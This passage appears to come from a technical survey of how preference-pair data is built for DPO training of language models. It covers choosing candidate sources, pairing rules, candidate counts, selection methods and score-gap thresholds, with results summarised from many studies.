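| Other models | Policy | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

When the chosen output always came from a model other than the policy, training made the policy slightly worse, even though the judge had scored the chosen output higher in every pair.

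He and colleagues suspect that the policy learns a shortcut when one model writes all the chosen outputs and another writes all the rejected ones. Every model has habits, such as favorite opening phrases, a typical length and a way of formatting lists. The DPO loss falls whenever the policy raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones, whatever distinguishes them. The policy can therefore lower the loss on every pair by favoring one model's habits over the other's, without learning which answers are better. It can learn this quickly because the habits appear in all the pairs, while any particular error appears in only a few. Learning the shortcut also widens the implicit reward gap, which shrinks the weight of every pair and leaves little signal for learning quality.

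If the policy's own outputs are always the rejected ones, every update makes the policy less likely to write the way it normally does. DPO does not control which text becomes more likely instead, and some of that text can be worse than either output in the pair.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, observed the same problem in safety training. They trained six policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, then sent each policy 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the most harmful rating on a five-point scale. The success rates below are averages over the six policies.

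| Source of the outputs | What decided the label | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger open model and policy | Source: larger model always chosen | 55% |
| GPT-4o and policy | Source: GPT-4o always chosen | 54% |
| Six models of similar size | Reward model | 28% |
| The dataset's original pairs | People | 26% |
| All eleven models | Reward model | 22% |
| Policy only | Reward model | 14% |

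Most of the improvement came from labeling the pairs with a reward model. Restricting the candidates to the policy's own outputs reduced the rate further. When GPT-4o supplied the chosen responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, which looks like success to someone monitoring only the loss.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen outputs from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores overlapped on the policy's own pairs. Attack rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately separable, since pairs that a classifier cannot separate at all may contain no consistent preference. Developers can run this check before training, and near-perfect separation suggests that a superficial feature reveals which output was chosen.

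Cleaning the text did not help. For one policy with a 51% attack rate, the rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected outputs, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after matching the outputs' relevance to the prompt. Each test used only 100 requests, so none of these results differs clearly from 51%. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, each policy's average score on five mostly multiple-choice tests varied by no more than two points between sources.

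### A teacher's outputs and earlier pairs

Tsai and colleagues included a response from GPT-4o among the candidates, but whether it was chosen depended on the ratings. They removed parts of this procedure one at a time, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy and GPT-4o as the rater, evaluation judge and opponent.

| Procedure | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
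|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each removal lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 10 points. The run without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from that checkpoint.

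Always choosing the teacher's response as the better one becomes less accurate as the policy improves. In the first round, GPT-4o, the teacher, rated its own responses 4.86 on average and the policy's 3.28. The two averages were equal by the second round, and the policy's was 0.26 higher by the third. This rule would still have marked GPT-4o's response as better in pairs where GPT-4o rated the policy's higher.

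Each round of the full procedure reused at most 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from two rounds earlier. Each round produced fewer new pairs than the last, so reused pairs could still make up a large part of the third round's data. Tsai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that without reused pairs the policy returns to old mistakes because its new candidates no longer contain those mistakes.

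The unadjusted win rates range only from 38.6% to 42.0%, and two of the removals barely changed them, so nearly all of the benefit depends on the length adjustment. Nobody has validated that adjustment for outputs as long as those of the full procedure. Each row also comes from a single run. The results are a good reason to try including a teacher's responses and some old pairs, but not to expect a gain of 6 to 10 points.

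### Weaker models

Models weaker than the policy can also produce useful pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes training 8-billion-parameter policies on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote one output and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the other. The policies improved, even though imitating weak outputs can make a model worse. In one example, the policy learned to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over those from a 1-billion-parameter one, and it got better at school mathematics, where it already outperformed both models.

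Each output's label again depends on its source. But neither output comes from the policy, so training does not systematically push the policy away from its own writing style. Much of the difference between the two sources is also a difference in skill.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the rejected outputs. They first trained their policies, Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems. They then ran DPO on a different set of problems. The chosen output was a GPT-4o solution that passed all the tests, and the rejected output was a program that failed at least one. The failing programs came from the policy, from the model it was trained from, or from a smaller model.

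All 18 combinations that used failures from a smaller model gave better policies than either kind of self-generated failure. As Cai and colleagues gradually replaced the original model's failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of held-out problems solved by the 14-billion-parameter policy rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. Generating the failures with smaller models took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the compute. Smaller models also supplied better rejected outputs for mathematics.

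This contradicts the idea that the policy's own mistakes are the most useful ones to correct. Cai and colleagues attribute the result to near misses, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program is `max(xs)`. The program `max(0, max(xs))` fails only when every number is negative, and it shares most of its content with the correct program, so the pair offers little contrast. The program `min(xs)` is also wrong, but it contrasts directly with the correct program.

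One experiment sampled eight failures per problem from the same small model and varied which one was used as the rejected output. Failures with a low probability under the reference model led to 63.1% of problems solved, compared with 61.9% for high-probability failures. The rejected output still has to resemble an attempt at the task. Random text of the same length added little beyond further training on the chosen solutions, while failed programs written for other problems did better than random text at every policy size.

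In the programming datasets, DPO helped even though GPT-4o wrote every chosen output and none of the rejected ones. The policies had already learned to write like GPT-4o, which probably made the shortcut of learning its style less harmful. The tests also guaranteed that every chosen program was correct. No reward model ranked the pairs, so the result may not carry over to tasks where the judge can be wrong.

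### Choosing a source for a particular policy

The best source of candidates can change during training. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three policies for two rounds with every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy outputs came from UltraFeedback, which draws on many models. A reward model, PairRM, ranked the outputs in every pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

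| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

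Llama always gained more from its own outputs than from other models'. Zephyr gained more from other models' outputs at first, but after training on them, it gained more from its own. Phi-2 hardly improved with either, and its differences are small enough to be noise.

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the policy rarely produces outputs that the judge scores highly, so it needs diverse examples from elsewhere. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it can already produce good outputs, and quality matters more than diversity. To test quality and diversity separately from the effect of on-policy data, they trained Zephyr on outputs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than those in UltraFeedback. In the first round of training, the Llama outputs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback.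 After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 8.6 points with the Llama outputs, 3.0 with more UltraFeedback, and 12.5 with Zephyr's own outputs, so quality does not explain all of the on-policy advantage.

Their test for the boundary between the stages needs only the judge:

1. For each prompt, take two outputs from the policy and two from the off-policy dataset.
2. Have the judge compare each of the policy's outputs with each of the others, which makes four comparisons.
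3. Count the wins over all prompts. If the off-policy outputs win more often, train on them, and otherwise train on the policy's own.

Llama's outputs won 62% of the comparisons at the start and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after a round of off-policy training, which is also when its best source changed. Across these models and two others, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own outputs, when it won 58% of the comparisons but still improved more on off-policy pairs.

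The boundary depends on the judge and the off-policy dataset as well as the policy, so a team that changes the judge or the dataset has to rerun the test. The test may also explain why outside outputs did better in He and colleagues' experiment, where the policy had not yet had any preference training.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference to open-ended writing. The results for Llama and Zephyr do not fit this well, because whether the data was on-policy made a large difference on open-ended instructions, in opposite directions for the two models.

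### Prompting for better and worse candidates

A team can also create contrast by giving one model different instructions. *CantoneseLLM v2* shows why the instructions should not decide the labels. Its developers needed to repair a policy that had stopped writing out its reasoning; the 8-billion-parameter version produced none in 64.5% of its outputs. For each of 60,850 prompts, they sampled two outputs with an added instruction to be extremely detailed and two without it. They assumed the detailed outputs would be better and labelled them as positive.

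The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored them the other way round. For the smaller model, plain outputs averaged 3.25 and detailed ones 2.79. The plain output won on 54.2% of prompts, the detailed one won on 19.9%, and the rest were ties. If the developers had kept their original labels, nearly three-quarters of the pairs with a clear winner would have trained the policy toward the lower-scoring output.

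They used the measured scores instead, combined with terms for language and length, and DPO recovered about half of the benchmark performance that the smaller model had lost in supervised fine-tuning. But they still required the chosen output to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, which made length part of the preference label. The benchmark's instructions are to answer with a single letter, and the share of answers containing only a letter fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after.

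### When to draw fresh candidates

Generating and scoring one fixed dataset takes the least compute, but the candidates become less on-policy during training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a variant in which developers generate one batch from the policy before training and mix it with existing off-policy pairs. This gives some of the benefit of on-policy data without keeping a judge available during training.

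Training in rounds takes more computation but usually gives better results. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues with GPT-4o as the rater, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose by 7.3 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 3.8 in the third, and Mistral's by 3.2, 3.7 and 4.8. Each round also used new prompts, so fresh candidates may not account for the whole gain. Over the three rounds, Mistral's outputs grew to more than five times their original length, which suggests that a judge's errors may build up from round to round.

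The three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs. In each round, generating the candidates took three to four hours, not counting rating and training. Since each round used a different third of the prompts, the policy generated no more outputs than it would have for one fixed dataset covering all of them. The rounds mainly added waiting time, because each one depends on the policy from the last. A team that reuses every prompt in every round has to generate and score outputs for all of them each time.

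At the extreme, candidates are regenerated almost continuously during training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that generating new candidates every ten steps worked almost as well as generating them at every step. On mathematics, an interval of 100 steps also worked, giving 58.9% accuracy on Math500 against 58.7% for regenerating at every step. On open-ended instructions scored by a reward model, the 100-step interval made training unstable, possibly in part because the prompt set was so small that 100 steps went through it about three times.

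Longer intervals make better use of hardware. If new candidates are needed at every step, generation has to wait for the latest update. With an interval of 10 or 100 steps, the policy can generate and the judge can score all the candidates for that interval in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues used eight GPUs for generation alongside 32 for training, a much larger set-up than offline DPO requires.

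Frequent regeneration also causes problems. In the mathematics experiments, online DPO with a fixed reference model was prone to collapse into very short outputs. Updating the reference model along with the generator reduced this risk. The policy's choice of next token also became much less varied during online and semi-online training on mathematics, so later candidates for the same prompt are more alike and the judge has fewer differences on which to base its ranking.

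## How many candidates to draw and which two to pair

After the reward model scores the candidates for a prompt, developers choose two to form the preference pair. The best choice depends on how many candidates they drew, because a larger pool contains more extreme outputs.

### Pairing rules on one example

Suppose a policy writes eight outputs for one prompt and a reward model scores them as follows.

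| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The scores have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The next table shows four pairing rules applied to them. The last column gives the probability that a person would agree with the judge's ordering if the scores followed the Bradley-Terry curve exactly.

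| Rule | Pairs | Score gap | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over H | 3.9 | 98% |
| Best against random | A over any one of the others | 0.7 to 3.9, average 2.0 | 84% |
| All pairs | 28 | 0.1 to 3.9, average 1.5 | 78% |
| Best against a low but not extreme output | A over G | 2.6 | 93% |

The most common rule pairs the highest-scoring output with the lowest. This gives the largest possible reward gap and so the most reliable label, but with eight candidates, DPO never trains on the six in between. Pairing the best output with a random one keeps the same chosen output, but over many prompts the rejected outputs resemble what the policy ordinarily writes.

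Training on all pairs uses the whole ranking. Before training, every pair has the same weight, so the first push on each output is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A wins seven comparisons and loses none, while D wins four and loses three, so the push on A is seven times as strong as the push on D. But one prompt then takes as much training as 28 prompts with one pair each, and even with perfectly calibrated scores, a person would disagree with about six of the 28 labels.

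Rejecting G instead of H avoids the most extreme output but narrows the gap. This hardly seems worthwhile with eight candidates, but doing so matters more in larger pools.

### How the gap grows with the number of candidates

If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores depends only on the number of candidates and the standard deviation.

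| Candidates | Best above the average (standard deviations) | Best above the worst (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

The gap grows more slowly as you draw more candidates. Going from 5 candidates per prompt to 100 takes 20 times as much generation and scoring but only about doubles the gap. For 60,000 prompts, that means 6 million outputs instead of 300,000.

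Policies trained on best-against-worst pairs stop improving well before 100 candidates, although drawing more should help if compute is available. With more candidates, the best output is better, the worst is worse, and the reward model is less likely to put them in the wrong order.

### Where best against worst stops working

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew up to 200 outputs per prompt from four models. These were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning, and the instruction-tuned versions of both that their developers released. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM scored the outputs, and each policy trained for one epoch.

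When the best candidate was paired with the worst, drawing more candidates did not reliably improve any of the four models. The fine-tuned Llama's results went up and down, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly and then declined. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2. It reached 31.9% with two candidates per prompt, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

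To find out which outputs were responsible, Xiao and colleagues marked seven points in each prompt's scores: the lowest, the highest, the average, and one and two standard deviations above and below the average. They took the output closest to each point and trained a separate policy on each pairing in which the chosen output scored higher than the rejected one. This gave 21 policies for each of the four models, or 84 in total.

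The best results came from choosing an output at or near the top and rejecting one about two standard deviations below the average reward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% when the chosen output was two standard deviations above the average and the rejected one two below. That was about 3 points more than with the best and worst of five candidates, and 5 points more than with the best and worst of the same 200 candidates.

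Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the combinations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 candidates per prompt. The results, again as length-controlled win rates, show how much the chosen and rejected responses each matter.

| Rejected output | Chosen: the best | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| The worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 49.1% | 50.7% |
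| 1 standard deviation below average | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Average | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 28.4% | – |

When the best output was the chosen one, results were almost the same whether the rejected output was average or two standard deviations below average. Results dropped sharply only when the rejected output was nearly as good as the chosen one or was the worst of all. A team can therefore pick the rejected output from a wide range between these extremes, and it doesn't have to be exactly two standard deviations below average.

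In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of outputs score more than two standard deviations below the average, which is four or five out of 200, so moving the rejected output up a few places in the ranking made a difference of 5 points. Xiao and colleagues also tried targets three and four standard deviations below the average, which did about as badly as the worst output. These results add little evidence, because the worst of 200 normally distributed scores is expected to lie only 2.7 standard deviations below the average. The output closest to either target would often be the worst one.

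Estimating a standard deviation takes many candidates, so Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The chosen output is the best of all the candidates, and the rejected output is the worst of five picked at random. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the average. In a normal distribution, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below, but the results above suggest this is close enough. In the eight-candidate example, the chosen output is always A, and the rejected output is H 62.5% of the time, G 27%, F 9% and E 2%.

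With this rule, all four models improved as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200. The gains also leveled off with a Skywork reward model as the judge. It is less clear whether the gains justify the extra generation. Another team had earlier trained the same Llama model with five candidates per prompt and ordinary best-against-worst pairs, and reported 48.2%. The best 400-candidate policy in the table scores only 2.5 points higher and required 80 times as much generation. The other team also reached 53.7% with five candidates and SimPO, a variant of DPO, so changing the loss can matter more than adding hundreds of candidates.

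A team that draws four to twenty candidates can keep pairing the best with the worst. With more than twenty, it should stop using the worst as the rejected response.

### Does overfitting explain the decline?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to the extreme pairs. As they increased the number of candidates from 5 to 400, the training loss fell further while the win rate did not improve. They also give a mathematical argument. For large pools, the expected distance between the best and worst scores is roughly

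$$2s\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

where *n* is the number of candidates and *s* is the standard deviation. (The formula is inaccurate for small pools. It gives 3.6 standard deviations for five candidates, where the correct figure is 2.3.) Xiao and colleagues put this distance into the DPO loss and conclude that the loss is already close to zero for such pairs, which leaves little to learn from.

The reasoning is mistaken because the DPO loss uses the policy's implicit rewards, not the judge's scores. A pair with a score gap of 6 therefore starts with the same loss and weight as one with a gap of 0.1. Extreme pairs can still lose weight sooner if their outputs are easier for the policy to tell apart, which depends on the text.

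The 400-candidate results show that the damage comes from using the worst output as the rejected one, not from the size of the gap. Pairing the best output with one two standard deviations below the average gave a win rate of 49.1%, while pairing one two standard deviations above the average with the worst output gave 39.4%. In a normal distribution, both pairs have about the same gap, roughly 5 standard deviations. When the worst output was the rejected one, replacing the best output with the one two standard deviations above the average narrowed the gap, but the win rate fell by 2.7 points.

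A likely reason is that the worst of several hundred outputs is often a bizarre failure, such as an answer that breaks off or switches language. The policy can lower the loss by quickly learning to avoid such outputs, but it rarely produced them anyway. The judge is also more likely to be wrong about outputs with extreme scores. Rarity alone is probably not the problem, because Cai and colleagues found that improbable failures made slightly better rejected outputs for programming. Those failures were real attempts at the problem, and tests had confirmed that they were wrong.

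### The chosen output's quality or the size of the gap

Best against worst widens the gap from both ends at once, so a better policy could be due to a better chosen output or to a worse rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a theoretical reason to expect that the chosen output matters more. If chosen outputs come from one distribution, π_c, and rejected outputs independently from another, π_r, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

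$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An output becomes more probable if it is more common among the chosen outputs than among the rejected ones. When β is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, π_ref and π_r cancel, and the best policy reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs. In that case training cannot make the policy better than its chosen examples. Training also doesn't directly change the probability of an output that appears in no pair, even if that output is excellent.

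The distribution of rejected outputs often matters less than that of the chosen ones. If a kind of bad output makes up 0.01% of the chosen outputs, the ratio of its chosen frequency to its rejected frequency is 0.002 when it makes up 5% of the rejected outputs and 0.001 when it makes up 10%. Training nearly eliminates it in both cases. But if the rejected outputs have the same distribution as the chosen ones, the ratio is 1 for every output and the policy learns nothing.

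The paper's experiments agree with this analysis. Changing the quality of the rejected outputs made little difference when the chosen ones stayed fixed, but better chosen outputs consistently gave better policies. Raising the quality of both while keeping the gap constant also helped. In Xiao and colleagues' table, moving the rejected output from average to two standard deviations below also changed little. The theory does not predict the harm from using the very worst outputs as the rejected ones.

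He and colleagues tested absolute scores in the same pipeline they used to compare judges, and found that high-scoring pairs gave better policies. Their changes to how pairs are built, which also included mixing the policy's outputs with other models', raised the benchmark average by 2.46 points in total. They recommend that both outputs score at least 8 and differ by 2 or 3 points. No pair can meet both conditions on their scale of 0 to 9, because two outputs that score at least 8 differ by at most one point. A team can apply the minimum to the chosen output alone, since its quality matters most according to the theory.

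A minimum score also shifts the mix of prompts toward easy ones, since the policy scores well on them more often. He et al. found a related effect when they selected prompts by the variance in scores across five outputs from different models. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave better policies than those with a variance above 3, and selecting prompts this way added 1.07 points to the average across benchmarks. Low-variance prompts rarely offer large gaps, so this too suggests that a team should not just look for the largest gaps.

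In the example, these results favor keeping A as the chosen output and suggest that it matters little which of E, F, G or H is rejected. Pairing F with H would be a poor choice despite the gap of 1.4, because training would raise the probability of a below-average output.

### A score that picks the best answer may build poor pairs

A judge that reliably picks the best output may still misrank the weak ones. Suppose two judges both rank output A first, but one ranks H last and the other ranks E last. If the best output is paired with the worst, the first judge's ranking gives the pair A and H, while the second's gives A and E.

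Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, measured how much this can matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model generated engine designs that had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement. The judge scored each design separately for feasibility and mass. Cieślak and Łubiński combined the two scores in several ways, built 4,000 pairs with each combination, and trained a policy on each set with DPO. Every policy then generated 16 designs per requirement, and the same selection rule picked one of them. The last column shows how often the selected design met both conditions, averaged over three runs.

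| How the designs were ranked | Feasibility advantage of the chosen design | Mass-error advantage of the chosen design | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility score plus mass score | 0.64 | 0.11 | 59.6% |
| Feasibility weighted by 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 57.1% |
| Feasibility weighted by 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 77.0% |
| Feasibility threshold, then mass score | 0.48 | 0.63 | 75.8% |

The weight of 0.005 had worked best for picking a single design on validation data. But the chosen and rejected designs in its pairs differed mostly in mass and hardly in feasibility, so the policy had little chance to learn what makes a design feasible. Pairs built with the plain sum differed mostly in feasibility and hardly in mass. The two successful rules built pairs that differed clearly in both, although they had only 15% of their pairs in common.

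The mismatch does not always appear. In a second test, on programs for processing heart recordings, the weight tuned for selection and the threshold rule shared 80% to 99.5% of their pairs, and the resulting policies performed almost equally. Cieślak and Łubiński also used that test to check a formula that chooses the training weight by looking for a balanced difference on both properties. The weight it chose did 34 points worse than the threshold rule with a Llama model and 19 points worse with a Phi model. Measuring the average difference between chosen and rejected outputs on each property is still a useful check because it takes little compute and can reveal that a property is missing from the pairs, but confirming that the pairs work requires a training run.

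### Active pair selection

Active learning methods pick the pairs from which the policy should learn most. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method with random selection in online DPO. The method first keeps the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, meaning those where its own outputs are least probable on average. From the response pairs for those prompts, it selects the ones with the largest implicit reward gap in either direction, and a judge then labels them.

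The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to Skywork-Reward-V2 and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own outputs are so informative that a random pair is good enough.

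Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness and some of the runs with random pairs collapsed. With random pairs, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another, while with active selection it barely changed. The effect was much smaller with the other models, and active selection did not raise their win rates either. Oh and colleagues tested only this selection method and did not compare it with pairing the best and worst candidates.

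The case for active selection is stronger when each label is expensive. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) covers the case where people must label the pairs and generating outputs costs little. Developers generate a large pool of outputs, then use a statistical criterion to choose pairs for annotators based on how much each label should improve the final policy. On synthetic problems, film reviews and a dialogue dataset, this method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common selection rules. A reward model that scores single outputs removes most of this advantage, because scoring eight candidates already orders all 28 pairs. The method is more relevant to teams that use an expensive pairwise grader.

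### Stopping early on easy prompts

Developers usually draw the same number of candidates for every prompt, although some prompts need fewer. If the first few outputs all score about the same, further ones are unlikely to be much better. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, turn this into a stopping rule:

1. Generate three outputs and score them. With fewer, the method cannot estimate both the average and the spread of the scores.
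2. Assuming that scores are normally distributed, estimate how much the best score is likely to rise if sampling continues.
3. Stop if the expected rise is worth less than the cost of another output, which the developers set in advance. Otherwise generate one more output, update the estimates and repeat step 2, up to a maximum such as 32.

In the eight-candidate example, A is 1.4 standard deviations above the average. If the measured average and standard deviation are exact, a ninth output has about a 9% chance of beating A and would raise the best score by 0.05 points on average. A team should stop at eight if a gain of that size doesn't justify generating another output. The full method gives a slightly different answer because it also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates and for the outputs that could follow the ninth.

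Wan and colleagues used the rule to pick answers on AlpacaEval 2, without training any policy. The judge was a reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | Win rate with 32 outputs | Win rate with early stopping | Average number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

Early stopping avoided generating 55% to 88% of the outputs but lost 1 to 3 points. Wan and colleagues also propose it for building preference data, where it should find a good chosen output with fewer samples. It is not designed to find a suitable rejected output, but Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary one is good enough. When a score is extremely low, the method replaces it with the average before updating its estimates, because a single outlier would otherwise make the spread look much larger than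 it is.

The rule also slows generation. Each decision depends on the previous score, so you cannot generate all the outputs for a prompt at once. Working on many prompts in parallel, or adding outputs in small batches, reduces the delay.

### A complete recipe: LLM-jp-4

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, give full details of how they built the preference data for two Japanese models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They took most of the prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data and built a separate dataset from each model's own outputs:

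1. The model generates four outputs per prompt, at a temperature of 1.0.
2. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, grades each output for helpfulness with a whole number from 1 to 10. For safety prompts, it uses a separate scale from 1 to 5. Its instructions are to grade mainly the final answer and not to penalize longer or shorter reasoning.
3. The highest-scoring output becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring output the rejected one. If several outputs tie for the top grade, the program picks one at random. If several tie for the lowest, it keeps up to two, which gives two pairs with the same chosen output.
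4. For helpfulness, the top grade must be at least 7 and the gap at least 2. For safety, the top grade must be at least 4 and the gap at least 1.
5. The program discards a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

Grades of 8, 8, 5 and 5 would produce two pairs, with one of the 8s chosen over each of the 5s. Grades of 8, 7, 7 and 7 would produce no pairs because the gap is too small, and nor would 6, 3, 2 and 2, because even the best output is not good enough. A pair with answers of 300 and 500 tokens would fail the length test.

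This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Both trained for two epochs with β = 0.5, five times the usual value.

Several of these choices agree with the experiments above. The worst of four outputs is only about one standard deviation below the average, so pairing the best with the worst is safe here, and the minimum grade protects the quality of the chosen output. The length rule removes pairs whose outputs differ greatly in length, but if the judge gives longer answers higher grades, the chosen output could still be 1.4 times as long as the rejected one in every remaining pair. A team can check for this by comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected outputs after filtering.

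Liu and colleagues build training data only with models under open-source licenses, which excludes GPT-4o, Claude and Llama. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning, so it may favor outputs that imitate its own style. They do not compare the models before and after DPO, so we can't tell from their benchmark results how much the preference data helped.

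## How a threshold on the score gap changes the training set

After pairing the outputs, developers can discard the pairs whose score gap falls below a threshold. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also changes which prompts and outputs the policy trains on.

### Why near-ties cause trouble

Suppose 55 people out of 100 would prefer output A to output B. A policy that matches this preference exactly has an implicit reward gap *z* for which σ(*z*) is 0.55. If *p* is the share of people who prefer the chosen output, the ideal gap is

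$$z^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, also conclude from the form of the ideal DPO policy. At β = 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two outputs should move 2 nats apart and then stop. For a preference of 95 to 5 the ideal gap is 2.94, or 29 nats.

The standard DPO dataset records only that A won. With this hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training always favors a wider gap. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved that the implicit reward gap of every pair grows toward infinity in a simple case where each output appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust its probability freely. β affects only how quickly the gap grows. At a gap of 0.20, where training on the 55-to-45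 pair should stop, the pair still has a weight of 0.45, barely less than its initial 0.5.

A reward model that slightly favors one kind of output can rank it first in all of 100 similar near-ties, so the policy learns a strong preference from a weak one. Labels from many people would partly correct this, because about 45 of the 100 would favor the other kind, and the opposing updates would leave the policy with a preference close to the right strength. If the small score differences are random noise instead, the reward model's labels contradict each other and much of the training on them is wasted.

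Chen and colleagues observed something like the second case in machine translation. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a reference. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and paired the two with the closest scores to make a near-tie. When they added the near-ties to the clear pairs, DPO produced worse translations. The implicit gap hardly grew on the near-ties, and on held-out clear pairs it averaged 2.4 instead of 8.2 at β = 0.1. So in a single epoch, the near-ties mainly held back learning from the clear pairs. The unlimited growth in Fisch and colleagues' proof is a greater risk when a policy trains long enough to memorize individual pairs.

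The judge also makes the most mistakes on pairs with small gaps. At a gap of 0.2, a person would disagree with a calibrated judge's ordering 45% of the time. If the labels come from another source, the gap can be negative. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in popular preference datasets, a reward model scores the rejected output at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs.

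### The RS-DPO rule

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model, scored them with a reward model and considered all 120 possible pairs. They kept a pair if

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(y_c)-r(y_r)}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where η is the cut-off and τ is a temperature that rescales the scores. This is the same as requiring a score gap above τ ln(η/(1−η)), so the two settings amount to a single threshold. For example, a cut-off of 0.85 at temperature 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.80 at temperature 1 both require a gap of about 1.39. On the same prompts, the two settings kept 63,796 and 63,938 pairs.

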